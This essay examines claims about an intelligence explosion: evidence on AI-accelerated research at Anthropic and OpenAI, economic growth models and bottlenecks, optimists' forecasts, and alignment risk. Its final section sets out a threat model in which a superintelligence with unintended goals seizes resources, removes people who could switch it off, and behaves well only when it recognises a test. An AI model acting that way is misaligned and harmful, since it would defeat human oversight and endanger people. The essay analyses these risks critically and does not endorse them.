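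Other figures come from counting work rather than surveying people. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This share is a poor measure of speed, because a company could let AI write all of its code and be no faster if its engineers took as long to check the code as they used to take to write it. A more informative figure is the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate the work, so the 26 per cent is too high if they underestimated how much supervision the tasks needed.

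OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But a person had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't confirm OpenAI's results. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

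Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate how much AI speeds up its research, since a firm that seems to be ahead attracts investors, but it also has a reason to keep its figures low. Its safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI may speed up research before the company has to treat the risk as more serious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speed-up, but one below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

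METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, by her reading, Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

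### Other explanations

Models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. METR accepts that such reasons probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The best alternative explanation came after METR's report, in a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry's best scores had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started training models to reason step by step by rewarding them for correct answers. Almost all of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing like it until late 2025. OpenAI's jump came before coding agents were much good, which counts against the idea that such agents caused Anthropic's similar jump. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off benefit from training models to reason, and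 Anthropic got it a year later.

This fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and needs no feedback loop. It fits less well with METR's view that AI's contribution has grown over the past year, and with signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months. Outsiders have to trust METR on these points.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis, considers two further explanations for the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview. The first is that Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. METR's access lets it reject faster growth in training computing as the cause of the acceleration since then. The second is that Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. METR raises the opposite possibility, that other companies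 tune more than Anthropic does.

An industry total can accelerate even when no single company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from earlier in 2026, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose, even though neither company's own rate did. The best score in the industry can also accelerate this way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

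Ramez Naam, who found that AI at OpenAI succeeds reliably only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, argued in September, before METR's report, that performance on the company's real research tasks was flat. OpenAI's later figures, in which success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, are hard to reconcile with no progress, but two data points can't show whether progress is speeding up. Naam's evidence is also about reliability, and an assistant that fails often can still save time if researchers can spot its failures quickly. His evidence therefore counts more against the idea that AI is about to run the research alone than against the idea that it speeds up researchers' work.

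### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In July 2026, several months before METR's report, Tom Cunningham and colleagues modelled whether AI's help with AI research could make the acceleration self-sustaining. Even if a company's models now improve twice as fast as before, the acceleration might not be self-sustaining, because it might come from a large one-time boost whose effect will fade.

To see why the speedup would wear off, suppose each step forward takes twice as much research as the last. A company that doubles its research effort every year then takes about one step a year. Now suppose AI suddenly doubles each researcher's output. The company moves faster for a while, but the steps keep getting harder, and it returns to one step a year once it is about one step ahead of where it would have been. To keep taking two steps a year, it would have to quadruple its effort every year,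 so AI would have to double researchers' output every year on top of the company's own growth.

Sustaining twice the old pace would therefore require AI's contribution to keep growing. Anthropic has kept up its faster pace for only about a year, so a one-time boost could explain it.

For the loop to sustain itself, progress would have to keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding people and computers. That requires a feedback exponent above 1, which in this example means that each step more than doubles the research the AI can do. No AI company has come close to testing this. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's rule would make research about 1.6 times faster each year if improvements didn't get harder to find. METR showed that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster, but did not show that Anthropic could do without that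 growth.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, more than a year before METR's assessment. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mostly agreed that AI would gradually change from an assistant into a developer that works on its own. They disagreed about what would happen next, and university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies.

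This difference may arise because company researchers see unreleased models and know how much they use them, or because university researchers have less reason to believe in the product. METR's findings give some support to the first explanation, since part of the acceleration appears only in models that outsiders couldn't use. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves. But 25 people are too few to represent the field, and people who worry about automated research may have been more willing to talk about it.

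*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, also came out before METR's report. Its authors, all writing in a personal capacity, include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. As Stan reports, they argue that AI able to automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

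They think this could bring medical cures years sooner, but they fear that society would be unable to adapt in time, people would lose control of the systems, and whoever had the AI would escape the usual checks on power. They urge governments to prepare now, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

The paper shows that senior people at rival companies take an explosion seriously enough to warn about it in public, but not that one has begun. Much of its evidence about current automation is Anthropic's own data, so it doesn't independently confirm what Anthropic reports. The paper's advice doesn't require certainty, though, because a one in five chance of suddenly running out of time to act would be reason enough to prepare.

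### Telling a one-off speed-up from an explosion

The most useful measure is how long each equal gain takes. Suppose a gain in Anthropic's index that used to take 12 months now takes 6. If AI gave research a single push, the next gains might take 8, 10 and then 12 months as the effect wore off. If AI's contribution keeps growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, the next gains will keep taking 6 months. In an explosion, they would take perhaps 4 months, then 3, then 2. At its present pace, Anthropic has had time for only two such gains since October 2025, so another year of data would make these cases much easier to tell apart.

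The gains would also have to appear outside benchmarks. METR warns that its estimate may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. If models learn to pass tests twice as fast but get no better at choosing experiments, the people choosing them will limit the pace of research. A strong sign of an intelligence explosion would be AI that designs useful new experiments, and research projects that go no slower without human supervision.

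A company that couldn't get more computers would also provide useful evidence. If a chip shortage held its hardware fixed for a year and its models still improved faster and faster, better software would be the only plausible explanation. If progress slowed immediately, hardware had contributed more to earlier progress than METR's guess suggests.

OpenAI's progress can help test nostalgebraist's explanation. Its models already made their jump from training in reasoning in 2024. If that training also explains Anthropic's jump, there is no reason to expect another at OpenAI. If AI agents explain it, OpenAI's progress should speed up again, because its researchers now have capable agents too.

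## The fourth claim: superintelligence rapidly transforms science and the economy

Even if an AI began improving itself at an accelerating rate, most nurses, farmers and builders might notice nothing for years. Before their work changes, the AI has to discover something useful, engineers have to turn it into a product, and a factory has to make it. People who expect a rapid transformation think machines will take over all of these steps. More research effort would speed up invention, the inventions would include capable robots, and the robots would build factories that make more robots.

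### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a century's worth of technological progress is likely in the decade after AI systems collectively do as much research as people do. It illustrates this pace with a scenario in which everything people invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives within ten years, so that astronauts walk on the moon in 1929 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

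Their estimate applies the equation from the debate about AI research to the technology of the whole economy:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so doubling research effort makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They set β at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same effort brings progress less than a fifth as fast. Research effort has been growing by about 4 per cent a year, which gives steady technological growth of

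0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

A century's progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. To reach it immediately, research effort has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly as before, so effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to keep up. Over the decade, research effort has to rise by a factor of

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

That is roughly one doubling a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could easily supply. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but better algorithms and more computers still multiply AI research effort fivefold a year. After ten years, that effort is ten million times as large. (They later write "ten billion-fold", which doesn't match their yearly figure.) According to the equation, this would bring more than 300 years' worth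 of progress.

The equation includes only thinking, but research also needs laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give physical work and equipment a 30 per cent weight in research. They find that a tenfold speed-up would then take about 3.7 times as much extra thinking, and they allow for ten times as much to be safe.

This adjustment is less cautious than it looks, because their formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the number of laboratories stayed fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and make progress about 2.5 times as fast. They concede in a footnote that if many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, ten million times the effort might barely produce a tenfold speed-up, even before allowing for ideas getting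 harder to find.

They have reasonable answers. The number of laboratories wouldn't stay fixed, since people could leave the thinking to AI and run experiments instead, with robots joining them later. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing old data. They also argue that rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on simulation could add up to a century's progress even if medicine stood still. But such advances would help cancer patients much less than a century of medical progress would.

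### Factories that build factories

Today a company that buys more machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If robots with human-level AI could do nearly all skilled physical work, they could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations those robots need. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

They suppose that an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of the factories are used for this, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Robots might multiply faster. A robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock could do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. Even with running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months, and the owner could then buy another.

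The calculation for robots applies only to the start of such a boom. Once there were millions of robots, nobody would pay $250,000 a year for the work of one, and many jobs don't need doing at night. Such robots also don't exist yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expect rapid improvement.

Raw materials would matter later. Solar panels covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. With current designs, they would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times what geologists believe could be mined. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that better technology could use poorer ores or replace the copper. That may be right, but either solution would take more research and construction.

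### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises more than 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year doubles every two years and eight months, compared with every 35 years at the 2 per cent typical of rich countries.

Their main argument depends on what happens when a society can buy more workers. A country that becomes twice as rich can build twice as many factories, but it can't double its adult population. If AI can do people's work, it can build twice as many AI workers too. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment should produce twice as much, because they can copy what the first half already does. The larger economy also does more research. Past data suggest that doubling research raises productivity by about 25 per cent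 in the long run. Doubling everything therefore makes output

2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as large

Each round of investment pays for a proportionally larger one, so growth accelerates. Something like this may have happened for most of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas. The acceleration stopped when richer families began to have fewer children.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could reach 30 per cent a year without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They calculate that hardware matching one worker costs about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. At that price, an economy would have to invest about 20 per cent of its output to grow that fast, which is a normal share. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, which is within the range of expert estimates, the hardware costs $150,000 and the economy would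 have to invest everything it produced. Neither price includes a robot body. Falling hardware costs help their case, but the result depends heavily on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows well.

They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous. From the 1780s England tried to keep its industrial machines secret by forbidding their export and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had abolished them by the 1840s. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban on AI would last forever, but even a twenty-year delay should trouble someone who expects a transformed world within ten years.

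### When the remaining work sets the pace

The bottlenecks that could hold back AI research can also hold back any other work. If a company needs 100 days to bring a product to market and AI does 90 days of that work instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the process gets only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes.

The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Suppose people spend $50 on software and $50 on nursing. Software then becomes a thousand times cheaper, and they buy ten times as much of it. They now spend 50 cents on software, and nursing makes up 99 per cent of their spending. Even if software keeps improving rapidly, the economy will hardly grow unless nursing improves too. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out that playing a string quartet still takes four musicians.

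Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. But growth could also stay slow even if nearly everything were automated, because the few essential tasks that remained would limit it.

History gives the sceptics some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of recent work by Charles Jones, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, aeroplanes and the internet arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity hasn't risen in proportion.

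Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much such "weak links" matter. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by only 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and they put mental work at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, even AI that did all mental work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

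These results are so low partly because they assume that nothing else changes, so the people who did the mental work sit idle. If those people moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as anyone else, the gains would be much larger.

| Share of tasks AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3, freed workers idle | σ = 0.3, freed workers move | σ = 0.5, freed workers idle | σ = 0.5, freed workers move |
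|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The hundredfold gain in the last row is Erdil and Besiroglu's example. It means growth of 58 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but less than 10 per cent if it takes fifty. The table overstates AI's effect, because a lawyer can't retrain as an electrician overnight and no AI is infinitely good at anything. Output can still increase enormously despite weak links, which mostly slow the increase and make it depend on the last tasks that only people can do.

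Jones and Tonetti then model automation spreading over time through both research and production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

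The historical figures behind this are shaky. Jones and Tonetti call part of their measurement "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT how quickly firms had automated tasks. Their main result is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum fell to 0.1 percentage points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, each idea improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors would concentrate on whatever was holding up the economy, because that would be most profitable. The model also has no AI workers that a company could add by buying computers. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040,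 compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner. Both objections are fair, but neither critic offers a rival model with numbers, as Coey admits. The dispute is largely about how soon machines will do the human work that is hardest to automate, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night.

### A new drug

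Medicine provides an example of this remainder. Suppose a superintelligence sets out to develop a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease. The times below are rough, and those in the third column are guesses.

| Stage | Today | With unlimited thinking | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it | 4 years | 6 months | Chemists have to make the molecule, and cells have to grow |
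| Testing it on animals | 1.5 years | 1 year | Animals have to take it for months |
| Three rounds of human trials | 6 years | 4 years | Doctors have to recruit patients and wait for the disease to progress |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 3 months | Officials have to read, meet and decide |
| Total | 12.5 years | 5.75 years | |

The first stage gets eight times faster, but the whole process gets only about twice as fast. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent. It couldn't make a patient's brain age 18 months in a week. If a drug damages the liver after five years of use, someone has to take it for five years before anyone can observe the damage.

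The Covid vaccines are a real example of almost instantaneous design. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, and testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the eleven months in between.

Advocates of rapid progress can use the same example, because vaccines normally take many years to develop. Companies saved time on the Covid vaccines by running stages in parallel and starting production before they had results. Even so, the regulator's advisers didn't meet to discuss the Pfizer vaccine until almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule about giving public notice may have caused this delay. Some of the delay in medicine comes from institutions rather than biology, and people can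 change institutions. But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching Covid, an advantage that an Alzheimer's trial doesn't have.

Another answer is that more effective drugs are easier to test. Dario Amodei has argued that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. To detect an effect twice as large, they need about a quarter as many patients. If a drug stopped Alzheimer's completely, doctors might see the difference within months.

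MacAskill and Moorhouse add that simulations could replace some experiments, such as those on how the body absorbs a drug and gets rid of it. Accurate simulations would help a great deal, but researchers have to compare them with real patients to check their accuracy. Nobody can yet simulate a whole human body well enough to skip a trial.

The best answer is that AI could increase the number of new drugs even if each one still took years to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could raise the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Companies could also run many more trials at once. A superintelligence might therefore deliver few new treatments in its first five years, and then decades' worth in the next five. That would be a rapid transformation of medicine by ordinary standards.

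### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organizations take that long to adapt. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. A new model can appear within months of the last, but a hospital that wants to use it has to find out where it fails, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first their owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Productivity rose a lot only after they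 gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they think it should be. They cite a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had thought it accurate, but in real hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases.

Figures on use partly support them. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, cites an estimate that the usage rate of generative AI was 36 per cent in late 2025, up from about 30 per cent a year earlier. But only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day. By mid-2025, people were using it in 5.7 per cent of working hours.

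Members of the AI Futures Project replied that AI spreads unusually easily. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, and many doctors and lawyers started doing so without waiting for their employers to reorganize. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity, but an AI as capable as a good employee could read a company's manuals and adapt to the way it already works. New companies could also organize themselves around AI from the start and drive slower rivals out of business.

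The last point is the most persuasive, because competition can change an industry even if no existing company adapts. But a new hospital needs licences, buildings and its patients' trust, so competition works much faster in software than in medicine. Studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines found local jumps in productivity like those Noahpinion expects from AI. If each factory changes in a year, but at different times over forty years, national productivity will rise smoothly and slowly.

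In a later joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that AI with such abilities would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. So the history of electricity is good evidence about the AI that companies sell today, but much weaker evidence about machines that could plan how to reorganize a factory and then do it themselves.

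### What economic data show so far

National productivity figures are hard to interpret. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's claim that American productivity growth doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson thinks productivity follows a J-curve. When firms adopt a new technology, they first spend years reorganizing, which costs money and produces nothing that statisticians count. The benefits come later, in what he calls the harvest phase.

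AI alone could hardly have caused such a jump. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points. If AI made those additional hours 30 per cent more productive, total output would rise by about half a per cent. Doubling the usual productivity growth of around 1.5 per cent would take about three times that gain. Productivity growth also varies a lot from year to year, so one good year is weak evidence of a lasting change.

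The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for a transformation. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what the statistics should show if rapid growth driven by automation were on its way. These are five of his six signs:

- Firms can easily replace workers with machines, meaning that the elasticity between capital and labour is above 1.
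- Productivity growth is rising.
- Owners of capital receive a growing share of income.
- The stock of capital is growing faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not come before about 2100. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing, when it should have been speeding up if a singularity were near.

More recent figures are mixed. The share of American business income that went to capital rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. Nordhaus's test requires such a rise, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so today's AI can't explain most of it. Jones and Tonetti also cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, well below 1.

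The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps Nordhaus's tests up to date. It uses fixed rules to judge how strongly each indicator points to a takeoff, which makes it harder to select only the encouraging ones. The lab warns that even positive signs from every indicator wouldn't prove that explosive growth was coming.

Evidence against the claim doesn't prove much either. An elasticity estimated from decades of data on tractors and office computers can't show how easily firms could replace workers with machines that think. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, the first 75 years look the same whether or not machines eventually do everything. A sudden intelligence explosion might show up in national accounts only after it had happened.

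Investment should respond earlier, because companies have to pay for data centres before they can sell what they produce. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match, so they have more at stake than most forecasters. But railway investors in the 1840s also risked their own money, and many of them lost it even though the railways transformed the economy.

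## The fifth claim: the outcome will be good

AI could make the world richer overall and still leave most people worse off or dead. Optimists have described the good outcomes they expect in some detail, but they don't all expect the same one.

### The promised futures

Ray Kurzweil promises the most. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he still expects human-level AI by 2029. Renewable energy would meet all our needs by the early 2030s and help make food, water and housing abundant. In the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to digital neurons in the cloud. By 2045 this would make us a million times as intelligent. He expects upheaval in the job market before then, and told the podcast network TWiT that everybody would need a stipend.

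He also expects "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to your remaining life expectancy for every year you live. In the summary, he predicts it will come between 2029 and 2035. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) cites the book for a date of 2030 and for the claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. In a March 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he gave the date as 2032.

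Kurzweil says that people who look after their health already get back four months of life expectancy a year, which is hard to reconcile with the mortality data. Channel 24's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* describes a 2024 study by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues. In eight of the longest-lived countries and Hong Kong, life expectancy at birth rose by 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or less than three months a year, and the gains were mostly slowing. A 60-year-old American man loses about nine months of remaining life expectancy by his next birthday, so medicine would have to add about nine months a year to keep it constant. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* notes that most treatments aimed at ageing itself are still in early tests.

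Dario Amodei's forecasts are nearly as bold, but he explains more carefully how they might come true. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026.

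He argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

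Amodei also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150, and this forecast has much weaker support. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But he acknowledges those gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. He also admits we might not know within ten years whether we had succeeded.

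Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) predicted that AI would probably produce new insights in 2026, which it has since done in mathematics, and that robots might do useful work in the real world in 2027. Altman expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thought that by 2035 people might be starting to colonize space or connecting their brains to computers. He expected parts of daily life to stay the same, such as people loving their families and swimming in lakes.

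Elon Musk talks mostly about money and jobs. ABP Live's *Universal High Income, Free Goods* quotes him telling people not to save for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years they won't need to. Gulf News' *Elon Musk* reports that at the White House in September 2026 he predicted an "age of abundance" in which everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room, including himself.

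In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes, rather than predicts, that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well. He asks what would be left for them to do in that world, where human labour would be obsolete and people could alter human nature however they liked.

| | Health | Work | Wealth | Human nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Ageing solved by about 2035 | Large changes in jobs; people struggle mainly for purpose | Cheap energy, food and housing; a stipend for all | Brains merge with AI; intelligence grows a millionfold by 2045 |
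| Amodei | Most diseases defeated and lifespan doubled within 5–10 years of powerful AI | People stay useful for a while; later the economy needs a new design | Poor countries might overtake today's rich ones | More control over body and mind; no uploading within the decade |
| Altman | Faster cures, without dates | Whole classes of jobs disappear; people invent new ones | Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s | Many live much as they do now; some "plug in" |
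| Musk | Better care for everyone than the richest get today | Optional in 10–20 years | A high income for all; goods almost free | No specific claim |
| Bostrom | Machines keep bodies fit without exercise | Obsolete | Practically unlimited | Entirely malleable |

The predictions conflict most over what happens to people. Kurzweil thinks we will keep up with the machines by merging with them, while Altman expects many of us to carry on much as before. The predictions also differ on work. Altman thinks future jobs will look fake to us, as ours would to a medieval farmer, but will feel important to the people doing them. Musk said in October 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs, though at the White House he said only that jobs would change.

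Amodei and Altman disagree about who should have advanced AI. Altman wants to avoid concentrating superintelligence too much in any company or country. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and achieve "robust military superiority".

### What these futures take for granted

Each of these futures requires more than capable machines. The machines have to do what people want, and whoever controls them has to share the wealth and power they bring. Governments, courts and elections have to survive the change, and people have to like the result.

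The optimists argue for these conditions much less than they argue for abundance. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence is safe and well governed. Amodei describes what could happen if everything goes right. Altman says that we must solve the alignment problem and then spread access to superintelligence widely, but he doesn't explain how to do either. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't. Although these texts are good evidence of what people could gain, they give little reason to expect those gains.

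### Whether the machines would do what people want

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This counts against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. Suppose an AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. More intelligence would make it better at this. We might find the goal stupid, but the AI would have no reason to give it up, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them.

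Some philosophers reply that there are moral truths and that nobody can fully understand them without caring about them. If so, a superintelligence might have to be good. But a con man can understand why honesty matters to his victims. Defenders of the reply can say that the con man doesn't fully understand. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, so it would be reckless to build a superintelligence on the assumption that this view is right.

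The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It can't show that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals, since companies don't choose their AI's goals at random.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that training an AI to behave well may not give it the goals its developers intended. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI performs well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves, and nobody can read its goals off the numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good performance. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for having descendants by giving them a taste for sex and sugar. We still have those tastes, but we now use contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI that learned to be helpful in training might likewise want something that only happened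 to go along with being helpful.

A superintelligence could probably get more of whatever it wanted by using the land, energy and materials that people need to live. It would also have a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over. The real test would come with the first AI strong enough to do so, and if the methods failed, nobody would be left to try again.

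One reply from critics is that evolution is a poor comparison, because no one could inspect a brain and correct its flaws as it evolved. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations, examine its workings and retrain it. This is an advantage, but it helps less if the model can recognize a test and behave well only during the test.

Another reply is that AI will improve gradually, so developers will get many tries. Each model would be only a little more capable than the last, and older models could help check it. The strength of this reply depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Developers could learn a great deal from their mistakes if they had years between models, but with only a day between them, they would hardly have time to notice what went wrong.

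A third reply is that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing us. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could expand into space might leave us our share if it cared about us even slightly. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because you ask, though that is about the same fraction of his wealth. But some billionaires give money to strangers because they care about them a little. Nobody knows whether training on human writing would give an AI at least that much concern for us.

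Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that nobody can yet guarantee what a superintelligence would want. Their title makes a much stronger claim, which is true only if all of these replies fail. But even a one in ten chance that this claim is true would be an extraordinary risk to take to reach Kurzweil's future a few years sooner.

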